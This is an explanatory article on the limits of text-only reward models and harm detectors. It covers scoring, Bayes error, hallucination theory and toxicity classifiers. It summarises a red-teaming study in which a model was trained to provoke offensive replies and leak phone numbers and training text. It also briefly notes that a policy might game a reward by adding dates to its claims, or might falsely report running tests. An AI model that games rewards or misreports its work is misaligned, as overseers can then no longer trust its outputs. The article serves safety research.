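# Which undesirable model outputs a text-only reward model can detect

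## What a reward model sees when it scores an answer

A reward model scores a language model's answers with a single number, higher for better, and developers use these scores to train the language model. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of training methods that turned systems that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. Developers also use reward models to make undesirable outputs rarer. If the reward model gives insults low scores, a chatbot trained on those scores for many rounds should seldom insult anyone.

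The standard reward model is text-only, so it receives only the conversation and the answer when scoring. That is usually enough to detect an insult, because the insult is in the words. It may not be enough to detect a false date, a paragraph copied from a novel or a stranger's phone number, because whether the date is wrong, the paragraph copied or the number real depends on facts outside the text.

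### How developers make and use a reward model

The training data is a large set of comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better answer. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, can do the same job more cheaply. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, adds automatic signals, such as a known correct answer, as another source of labels. A reward model that learns from comparisons is also called a preference model.

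The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82% chance that an annotator will prefer A. If the annotator marked A as better, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If the annotator marked B, the loss is about 1.7, and training changes the weights much more, raising B's score and lowering A's. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%. Only differences matter, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical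 treatment of deep learning, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by attaching a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last word of the answer into one number. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, started as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open chat model with 72 billion parameters, and was trained for one pass over a set of human comparisons. Developers can test a reward model by holding back some comparisons from training and counting how often the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. *RewardBench* (2024) uses this kind of test, on which random guessing gets 50%.

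Developers then use the reward model to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The score and this penalty are the only training signals, so if the score does not reflect a falsehood in an answer, the update does not reflect it either.

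An LLM judge can replace the reward model in this loop. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. The judge must weigh accuracy, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail, but the prompt includes only the user's question and two answers, with nothing to check their accuracy against.

### What goes in and what stays out

A reward model is written as a function $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the conversation and $y$ is the answer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes how the software joins the two into one sequence, such as "What is the capital of France?" followed by "Paris", and feeds that sequence to the underlying language model.

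If a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the article is part of $x$, so the reward model can compare the summary with it. Earlier turns are also part of $x$, up to a length limit. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open reward models on sequences of up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), which was long enough to fit most of their examples in full.

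A text-only reward model receives only the text of the conversation. Unless someone includes them there, it does not get the sources behind a claim, the policy's training corpus, or the logs of what the policy did. If an answer says "I ran the tests and they all passed", the reward model gets that sentence without the test run. It also cannot check an answer with the people it discusses. If an answer reports that a town council approved a plan by seven votes to two, the reward model does not get the minutes, so it gives the answer the same score whichever way the council voted.

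### Stored knowledge

A text-only reward model has stored knowledge, meaning facts in its weights that were fixed when its training ended. The language model inside it was trained on an enormous amount of text, and its weights still hold much of what it learned.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes a reward model, built on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, that gives a meaningful score after every word. When the question was the capital of Italy, the answer "Rome" scored highest. With "It is Rome", the score dipped at first and rose sharply at the city's name. Adding "GA", which changes the answer to a town in the US state of Georgia, lowered the score, as did adding "also known as The City of Love". With the correct nickname, The Eternal City, the score fell at first and then partly recovered, although nothing in the conversation indicated which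 nickname was right.

How much of this a reward model can do depends heavily on the language model it is built from. Nikulkov trained standard reward models on the same comparisons, starting from Qwen3 models of different sizes, and tested them on RewardBench 2, which includes a factuality section. On that section, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 37.5, the 1.7-billion one 27.6, the 8-billion one 40.2 and the 32-billion one 72.6, so scores did not rise steadily with size. Greater factual knowledge does not fully explain the larger models' higher scores, since they also did far better on safety and mathematics. Size does not fully explain the scores either, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 59.8 after training on the same comparisons.

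The training comparisons matter too. Liu and colleagues also built a reward model on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, but trained it on 26 million pairs where Nikulkov had used fewer than 80,000, and it scored 79.8 on factuality. They credit the size and richness of the data. The extra pairs may have taught the model new facts or taught it to use facts it already had. We can't tell which from the scores, and the training set-ups also differed in other ways.

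A reward model can inherit value biases as well as factual knowledge from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two open model families, score value-laden words differently, even when the source and quantity of the comparisons used to train them are the same.

A model's stored knowledge is most reliable on facts that appear in many texts. Thousands of web pages name the capital of Italy, but few if any record the council's vote, and no page written before training ended can record a vote held last week. A model can also lack knowledge that it could in principle work out. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that the LLM judges of the time misgraded mathematics questions because they did not know the answers, and often made the same mistake they were supposed to catch.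 The remedy was to have the judge solve the problem first, without seeing the answers, and then to include its solution in the judging prompt. This helps a judge use the knowledge it already has but does not give it new facts.

### Labelling time and scoring time

Outside facts can enter at labelling time, when a person or an LLM judge decides which of two answers is better, or at scoring time, when the trained reward model evaluates a new answer from the policy.

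Labels made without checking can be wrong in a predictable direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues guarded against this with a strict protocol. Their annotators had to use a search engine for tasks that involve fact-checking, and for code they had an LLM run the program. To measure the effect of checking, the team had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs, each in a different way. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised that average by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain increased the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol with its tools increased it to 3.2. The 0.4 is hardly a gain, since reward models trained on the three sets beforehand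 already differed by up to 0.6. The 3.2 is much larger than that difference, though the tools included leading LLMs as well as search, and the benchmarks measure much besides facts.

Automated systems can also look up facts. *FLAME* (2024) describes a system that splits answers into single facts, checks each against retrieved documents, and uses the results to decide which answer in a training pair counts as the true one. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), by researchers at Cambridge and Apple, reports that giving LLM annotators web search and code execution improved their labels in many cases but not all.

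Better labels improve a reward model but do not give it the facts it needs to check a new answer. When an annotator looks up the year a bridge opened, the training data records which answer the annotator preferred, but not the page with the date. From many such preferences, the reward model can learn some dates and some general signs of a careless answer. When the policy writes about a different bridge, the reward model has only those signs and its stored knowledge to go on. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately uses this arrangement, training a small reward model on claims that a checker has verified and then using it to score new claims without retrieval. The score estimates how likely a claim is to fall within the base model's reliable knowledge, which is useful but does not verify the claim.

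One experiment used the same human annotations at each of the two points. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations on pairs of actions by AI agents, such as emails sent on a user's behalf. The annotations marked whether each action leaked sensitive details or left out something the task needed. The researchers then trained three small policies in two ways. In one, a reward model trained on the annotations scored new actions without access to them. In the other, an untrained LLM judge scored actions with the annotations for the same scenario in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of each policy's actions that neither leaked nor omitted anything.

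| Policy | Before training | Annotations learned into weights | Annotations shown at scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Using the annotations at scoring time gave better results in every comparison, though only narrowly in the first row. The comparison is not quite even, because the judge had the annotators' written reasons and their marks for omissions, while the trained reward model saw neither. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the untrained judge with and without the annotations. Without them, it picked the answer humans preferred about as often as chance, and training on its scores made the policy worse. With them, the same judge, its weights unchanged, was the best source of reward in the study.

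Other work scores answers using different material, so the systems it describes are not text-only reward models. *Graders should cheat* (2025) adds rating guidelines or image descriptions, some of them written by hand, to the grader's prompt. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a reward computed using an index of a text corpus during training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the reward depends on how many of an answer's claims an automatic fact-checker finds to be supported.

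### An early case: one chatbot, several detectors

Researchers encountered the problem when they were only trying to find these harms, before they were training chatbots against most of them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, and automatically searched the replies for harm. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others do.

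"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" uses a "red team classifier" $r(x, y)$, which takes a question and a reply and judges whether the reply is harmful. This is the same form as a reward model, and one experiment used the classifier as a reward model to train the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies. By the end, the classifier marked more than 40% of the replies as offensive. But each type of harm required a different $r$.

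The classifier for offensive replies was a small version of Gopher trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. It flagged 18,444 of the replies to half a million questions, or 3.7%. Its input had to include the conversation as well as the reply, because classifiers that ignored the dialogue history had poor accuracy. It needed no other information, since a reply like "You're an idiot" can be recognized as offensive without any research.

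Some of the same half-million replies also contained text from the training corpus, though their wording gave little sign of it. In one reply, the chatbot listed favourite books, including *Walden* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. It had copied the list from a blog, but the reply reads as small talk. Perez and colleagues found such cases by searching the corpus for any run of 13 consecutive words that also appeared in a reply. They found 1,709 replies with a match, and in 821 of them the matching words occurred exactly once in the corpus. A match shows that text recurs but doesn't establish harm, and the 1,709 replies include common inspirational sayings.

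The team generated 100,000 new questions meant to elicit phone numbers, and a pattern-matching rule found numbers in 3,206 replies. The rule detects whether a string has the form of a phone number but not whether the number belongs to anyone, so the team counted how often each one appeared in the training corpus. Of 2,790 unique numbers, 479 were in the corpus. About 200 of those belonged to helplines and similar services, and 72 appeared exactly once, including real personal mobile numbers. The count only helps trace where a number came from, so a number missing from the corpus could still belong to someone. The same method found 825 unique strings in the form of US Social Security numbers. Of these, 32 were in the corpus, and 31 of the 32 looked fake.

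Scoring one reply at a time cannot reveal bias between groups, although detecting it requires no outside record. Perez and colleagues put the names of many groups into the same set of questions and used their existing classifier to compare how often the replies about each group were offensive. The rates varied widely. The chatbot's replies about Jainist people were positive, while its replies about white men were often offensive.

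Perez and colleagues warn that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation, and they suggest training a single classifier on many harms. Such a classifier might well catch kinds of insults that nobody had thought to list, but it would not have caught the copied book list unless it happened to have memorized the blog post. Detecting the copying required searching the corpus, which a developer's own red team can do and an outsider cannot. An outsider who extracts private text from a model may therefore have no way of knowing that they have done so.

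## The limit on what can be detected from text alone

Dialogue-Prompted Gopher copied its list of favourite books from a blog, but it could have made up a list with exactly the same words. "You're an idiot" is an insult whether the model copied it or made it up. To state the difference precisely, let $h(x, y, w)$ be 1 if answer $y$ does harm in conversation $x$ when the state of the world is $w$, and 0 otherwise. The state of the world covers every fact outside the conversation and the answer, such as how a council voted, what a novel contains or who owns a phone number.

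A harm is text-determined if $h(x, y, w)$ has the same value for every possible $w$, and fact-dependent if the value changes with $w$. Informally, a harm is fact-dependent if changing some fact could make the same words in the same conversation harmless.

| Harmful answer | Fact that would make it harmless | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot" | None | Text-determined |
| A summary that reverses the conclusion of an article the user pasted in | None | Text-determined |
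| "DEEPSEEK contains three Ds" | None | Text-determined |
| "The council approved the plan by seven votes to two" | The vote really was seven to two | Fact-dependent |
| "I ran the tests and they all passed" | The tests ran and passed | Fact-dependent |
| A stranger's private phone number | The number belongs to nobody | Fact-dependent |

The test applies to single answers, so a broad category such as falsehood includes both detectable and undetectable outputs. The test also treats language and arithmetic as fixed, so no fact could make the incorrect letter count correct.

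A harm counts as text-determined whenever the text contains enough information to settle whether it is present, but it can still be hard to detect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large open chat model, was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has one D. The paper calls this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, whereas an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. Detection is harder still if a conversation includes an encrypted message and the public key, because the text determines what the message says but recovering it may take more computation than anyone has.

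### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose a text-only detector has to flag or clear each answer. When a harm is fact-dependent, the most that the detector can get from the text is the probability of harm,

$$p = P(h = 1 \mid x, y).$$

If the detector flags the answer, it errs with probability $1 - p$. If it clears the answer, it errs with probability $p$. The better choice is to flag when $p$ is above one half, and the chance of error is then the smaller of the two numbers. Averaging over all the answers that the detector receives gives the lowest error rate that any text-only detector can reach:

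$$\text{Err}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(p,\, 1 - p)\right].$$

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) develops ways to estimate it from data and traces the formula to Cover in 1968.

The same limit applies to a reward model, which gives a score rather than a yes-or-no answer. If the penalty for a score $s$ is its squared distance from the true value of $h$, the expected penalty is $(s - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$. Setting $s = p$ removes the first term, and no choice of $s$ affects the second, so $p$ is the best possible text-only score. For a text-determined harm, $p$ is always 0 or 1, so the second term and the Bayes error are both zero.

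A reward model can also use facts stored in its weights. In the actual world, every checkable claim is either true or false, so a reward model that stored every fact could in principle make no errors, even though it sees only $x$ and $y$. The lower limit on errors is above zero because training captures only part of $w$. For a real reward model, $p$ is the probability of harm given the text and whatever its weights store. This probability is close to 0 or 1 for a claim about the capital of Italy and somewhere in between for a claim about the council's vote.

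### A hundred claims

Suppose a policy makes 100 similar claims about local history and 30 are false. If nothing in the wording separates the false claims from the true ones, the probability $p$ that a claim is false is 0.3 for every claim. The detector makes the fewest errors by accepting all 100, which means it misses the 30 false ones.

Now suppose that 20 of the 30 false claims lack a date, and so do 10 of the 70 true ones. Two thirds of the 30 undated claims are false, so the detector should flag them all, wrongly flagging 10 true claims. One seventh of the 70 dated claims are false, so the detector should clear them all, missing 10 false claims. It makes 20 errors in total.

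Checking claims against outside records works much better than judging the text alone, even if the check is imperfect. Given 30 false claims and 70 true ones, a check that catches 90% of the false claims and accepts 95% of the true ones would, on average, miss 3 false claims and wrongly flag 3.5 true ones.

| Detector | False claims caught (of 30) | True claims wrongly flagged (of 70) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
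| No clue | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Missing date | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Lookup | 27 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

If the lookup is equally reliable on dated and undated claims, combining it with the date clue still leaves 6.5 errors, because the clue is too weak to change any of the lookup's results. The clue would still improve a score, because about 17% of the undated claims that pass the lookup are false, compared with under 2% of the dated ones.

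These totals treat a missed falsehood and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed falsehood is three times as bad, the detector should flag any claim with $p$ above one quarter. With no clue to separate true claims from false ones, it would then flag all 100.

A low error rate can also be misleading when harm is rare. If only one claim in 100 is false, a detector that labels every claim true has an error rate of 1% but catches nothing. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes this problem for any task in which one class is much rarer than the other. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful answer is scored as more suspicious than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the missing date alone gives 0.76.

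### Clues in the text

The missing date is an invented clue, but real answers contain several kinds of evidence about facts. The most reliable is contradiction. If an answer gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened and later gives 1934, at least one year is wrong, although the text may not show which. An answer can also contradict the conversation. Contradictions are text-determined, so a detector can find more of them by reasoning better. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, counts the letters in DEEPSEEK correctly by spelling the word out one letter at a time. Kalai and colleagues note that this overcomes the difficulty of receiving the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K.

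Detectors still often miss contradictions. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 ways to detect hallucinations, most of which read a language model's internal states. One test set was RAGTruth, in which a model answers from supplied passages and human experts mark the hallucinations. Much of the evidence is therefore in the prompt, but every method had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. A detector's error can be far higher than the Bayes error, which is the lowest error possible.

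A detector can also use general knowledge of the world to reject implausible claims, such as that a medieval monk took photographs, even if it has no information about the monk. Plausibility narrows the options but seldom leaves only one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge narrows the answer to a range of about 500 years, say 1500 to 2025. Picking the right year still takes about 9 bits of information, which further reasoning cannot supply. A reward model can therefore give a low score to a claim that a university was founded in the year 12, but 1962 and 1964 are equally plausible.

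Style can also reveal errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple rules based on the mean and spread of answer lengths matched or beat much more sophisticated hallucination detectors. The paper used short factual questions and counted refusals as hallucinations. Refusals are probably longer than one-word answers, so part of the effect may come from refusals rather than false claims.

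Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that people write differently when they are trying to deceive, but that language models write in much the same style whether the content is true or false. They studied deliberate misinformation from the models of 2019. A model that is unsure may leave traces that a model producing misinformation on request does not, so their result is compatible with the newer, more hopeful finding about style.

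Benchmarks can make style look more useful for detecting hallucinations than it is. HaluEval, a widely used test set, pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones generated by ChatGPT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu showed that comparing the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, without using any information about what a model knows. The same comparison did no better than chance on answers that models wrote freely. A reward model tested only on constructed pairs may be detecting how the pairs were built.

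### How stored knowledge grows

The remaining clue is whether a claim agrees with the knowledge stored in the reward model. Only this clue directly helps determine which of two equally plausible years is right, and its usefulness depends strongly on the model's size.

Li measured this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, chosen so that a model could not work out the answers by reasoning. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, which alone explained 91% of the variation. Li attributes this to a limit of about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Better training methods let newer models reason as well as much larger old ones, but they can't compress arbitrary facts. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for skills, accuracy at a fixed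 size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A small reward model built this year may be better than last year's at finding contradictions and implausible claims, but it probably won't store many additional obscure facts.

How often a subject appears in the training text matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then ran the references through an automatic checker. They scored each one from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models whose size they could compare directly, the scores followed

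$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that converts score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula explained about 60% of the variation. With the fitted values of 1.48 for $\alpha$ and 0.46 for $\beta$, a model ten times larger does about as well on a topic with 1,600 times less literature.

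Smith and colleagues suggest that models store more facts than they have dimensions, so the facts interfere with each other. Facts that appear often in the training text would leave a signal strong enough to stand out, and larger models would have less interference. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because they could not see any model's training text.

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, according to the fitted formula. That is a long extrapolation from one type of fact, but it gives an idea of how large a model would need to be to know rare facts. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for very rare facts.

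Both studies tested recall, in which a model has to produce the fact. A reward model only has to recognize whether a given claim is right, so it may do somewhat better on the same facts.

### Facts that stay out of reach

Size helps only if the fact was in the training text. Three kinds of fact stay partly or wholly out of reach.

Events after training are missing from a reward model's weights, and they make some of what it learned false. A reward model that learned the name of a mayor may still give that name a high score after the mayor has lost an election, and give the correct name a low one. For this reason, *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, distinguishes hallucination, which it defines as inconsistency with the training data or the input, from factuality, which is whether a statement is correct. A statement that the former mayor is still in office can therefore be false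 without being a hallucination under this definition.

A reward model trained on public text has no access to facts that nobody published, such as what happened at a family dinner, what a patient told a doctor, or whether a policy really ran its tests. A larger model trained on the same text would not have access to them either.

Models vary in how many rare, arbitrary details they can recall. Li's example is Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave false names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from the 2023 contest. This improvement came only from training a new model on more text, and a reward model with fixed weights does not gain such details. Li also found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the research area and one real piece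 of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

Some missing facts can't be looked up, such as a birthday that nobody recorded. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says that some real questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size, search tools or reasoning ability.

### Generating true statements and recognizing them

The policy and the reward model usually start from similar language models, so they tend to lack the same facts. Kalai and colleagues proved that the mistakes a language model makes when writing are connected to the mistakes it would make when judging whether text is valid.

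They divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They then set up a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements sampled from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. To turn a language model into a classifier, they accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate and $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model generates, then

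$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total probability the training distribution gives them. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make this gap small.

The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. It may accept an error, which means the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$. The same error appears in the test with a probability of only $1/(2|E|)$, so the model produces it at least twice as often.

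The classifier may also reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rejects make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also produces rejected statements about 10% of the time. Very little of that output can be valid, because each valid statement in it has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ and there are few of them compared with the errors. Nearly all of the 10% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the classifier's 5% error rate.

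For example, if a person's birthday never appeared in training, the classifier cannot tell the correct date from the other 364. It can do no better than chance on the balanced test, so it errs half the time. The formula doubles this rate, which gives an error rate near 100% for a calibrated model that always names a date, as expected from a guess among 365.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often such gaps occur. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of observations seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. The precise bound subtracts small corrections, which would lower the 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples, before subtracting $\delta$.

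Country capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. But repetition does not always prevent errors. Most publications are mentioned in several places, yet models have often invented references, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which would fit the uneven recall that Smith and colleagues measured.

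The inequality is only suggestive for reward models because it concerns a classifier built from the generating model's own probabilities. A separate reward model may be larger, or may have learned from labels that contain facts the policy lacks, and the inequality does not limit how much better it can be. The inequality also does not guarantee that a model that classifies well will write well. But a reward model with the same gaps in knowledge as the policy cannot identify the correct birthday among 365 possible dates any better than the policy can.

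A text-only reward can still discourage reckless claims, because a model can abstain, and "I don't know" is visible in the text. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. For the 100 claims about local history, setting $t$ to 0.75 makes the penalty 3 points. An undated claim has a one-third chance of being true, so its expected score is −1.67. A dated claim has a six-sevenths chance and an expected score of +0.43. A reward model based only on these probabilities could teach the policy to abstain instead of making undated claims, although the policy might learn to add dates to them. Either way, the reward model could not separate the 60 true dated claims from the 10 false ones.

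### Learning to detect falsehood from examples

Whether a detector can learn to close the gap from examples depends on whether those examples include falsehoods that someone has labelled as false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for a detector with unlimited time and computing power.

Karbasi and colleagues model detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. The game starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements that would be true in it. They call these sets languages, following an older branch of learning theory. The adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, as the truth, and also picks a set $G$ of everything a language model might output. The detector then receives the statements in $K$ one at a time, in an order the adversary chooses. The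 adversary may repeat statements, but each one must eventually appear. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to $G$ or to any particular world on the list, but it cannot check which world is the real one. After each step, it guesses whether everything in $G$ is true. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses after some finite number of steps are correct.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers. World $i$ contains all the multiples of $i$, and the true world is world 2, the even numbers. A language model that outputs only multiples of 4 never hallucinates, while one that outputs multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

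Detection from true statements alone is provably possible exactly when language identification is possible. In language identification, a learner sees the same stream of true statements and has to work out which world they come from. E. Mark Gold introduced the problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that only a limited range of collections of languages can be identified.

One half of the proof is easy. A detector that can identify the true world does so, then checks more and more of the language model's possible outputs against it. If any output lies outside the true world, the detector will eventually reach it.

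The other half shows how to turn a detector into an identifier. The identifier keeps a list of candidate worlds and removes any that lack a statement it has received. This eventually removes every wrong candidate except those that contain every true statement plus some false ones, which no true statement can rule out. The identifier therefore runs the detector on each candidate as if it were the output of a language model. The detector eventually flags the candidates with false statements as hallucinating, and the identifier chooses the earliest candidate on its list that passes both tests. Since a working detector would solve identification, detection is impossible wherever identification is impossible.

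The multiples example is not such a case, although Karbasi and colleagues say it is. The smallest multiple of $i$ is $i$, so once $i$ has appeared, the smallest number seen so far identifies the world. The theorem does not depend on this example.

A different example does show the obstacle. The statements are "the festival will take place at least 1 time", "at least 2 times" and so on. The festival may end after any number of years, or it may never end. A language model outputs all of these statements, so its outputs are all true only if the festival never ends. After the detector has seen the statements up to 12, the next one may be false, or it may be true but not shown yet. If the detector classifies the language model as correct, the adversary can repeat old statements until the detector reverses its verdict, then supply number 13, and continue this way so that the detector never settles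 on an answer.

Labelled falsehoods remove this obstacle. In the second version of the game, the detector receives every possible statement in some order, each labelled true or false. It declares that the language model hallucinates if it finds a statement labelled false in $G$, and otherwise declares that the model does not. If $G$ contains a falsehood, it will eventually appear with its label, so this method works for every countable collection of worlds. In the festival example, one label marking "at least 13 times" as false is enough for the detector to decide.

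Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for RLHF and other methods based on feedback. It does support them, but only narrowly. The labels work because they add facts from outside the text, and the detector in the proof does not generalize from them. It detects that the language model produces falsehoods only after somebody has labelled one of them. Preference data is also a weaker kind of label, since an annotator may reject an answer for being rude or too long.

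The theorem also shows only that the detector is eventually right. It doesn't bound how many labels this takes, and the detector gets no sign that it has reached that point. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples the detector needs and whether the method works when some labels are wrong. They also assume that a true statement stays true, whereas in practice an event such as an election can make earlier labels wrong.

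The detector in the game also gives one verdict on the whole output set $G$, so it declares that the language model hallucinates if $G$ contains even one false statement. Almost any real chatbot would fail that test, so a developer would learn little from the result. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a looser version, in which the detector decides whether the density of hallucinations is above some threshold. But a reward model has to score one answer to one prompt, often about a fact that nobody has labelled, and the game has no prompts and no verdicts on single answers.

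## Insults, toxicity and tone

Insults, threats, sexual content, condescension and flattery can be identified from the text alone more often than other harms, and classifiers that read only text find most of them. Some cases still depend on who is speaking, who is listening or whose standard of politeness applies.

### From text to score

One kind of toxicity classifier is built like a reward model but gives a probability for each label, such as "toxic" or "threat". Another kind writes its verdict in words. Meta's model card *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes a widely used safety classifier that reads the conversation, writes "safe" or "unsafe", and adds the codes of any of its 14 harm categories that the text violates. The classifier's score is the probability that its first word is "unsafe", and developers choose a threshold above which they treat the text as harmful.

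The same kind of score can serve as a reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of classifiers from the Qwen developers, reports that training a language model with feedback from one of them made the model substantially safer and kept it helpful.

Written rules allow finer scores. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines severity scales for 11 topics, with level 0 for safe answers and levels 1 to 4 for increasingly severe ones. The levels depend on features such as whether an answer warns against a harm or supports it, and whether it targets one person or a whole group. Yin and colleagues also found that a classifier's probability of "unsafe" is only weakly related to severity. A developer who uses that probability as a penalty may therefore punish a mild insult about as heavily as a vicious one.

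### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Most studies report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, put 128 labelled examples in the prompt of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and reached 97.1% on TextDetox, a set of online comments, half of them toxic. Scores are much lower on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts to a chatbot. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, measured 67.6% for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their best classifier, which they rewarded for stating the user's intent correctly, reached 74.3%. The Qwen report gives 82.8% for its 8-billion-parameter classifier in a lenient setting. The two test sets may differ, because WildGuard, an older classifier, also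 scored more than five points higher in the Qwen report than in *Paved with True Intents*.

Toxic text is rare in real chats, which may explain part of the gap between TextDetox and ToxicChat. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 92% if half the texts are toxic, but only 63% if one in twenty is, because wrong flags then outnumber correct flags.

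These figures are for text that people wrote, while a reward model scores a policy's answers. On answers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's scores ranged from 69.8% on the SafeRLHF benchmark to 92.7% on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Both benchmarks cover many harms besides toxicity.

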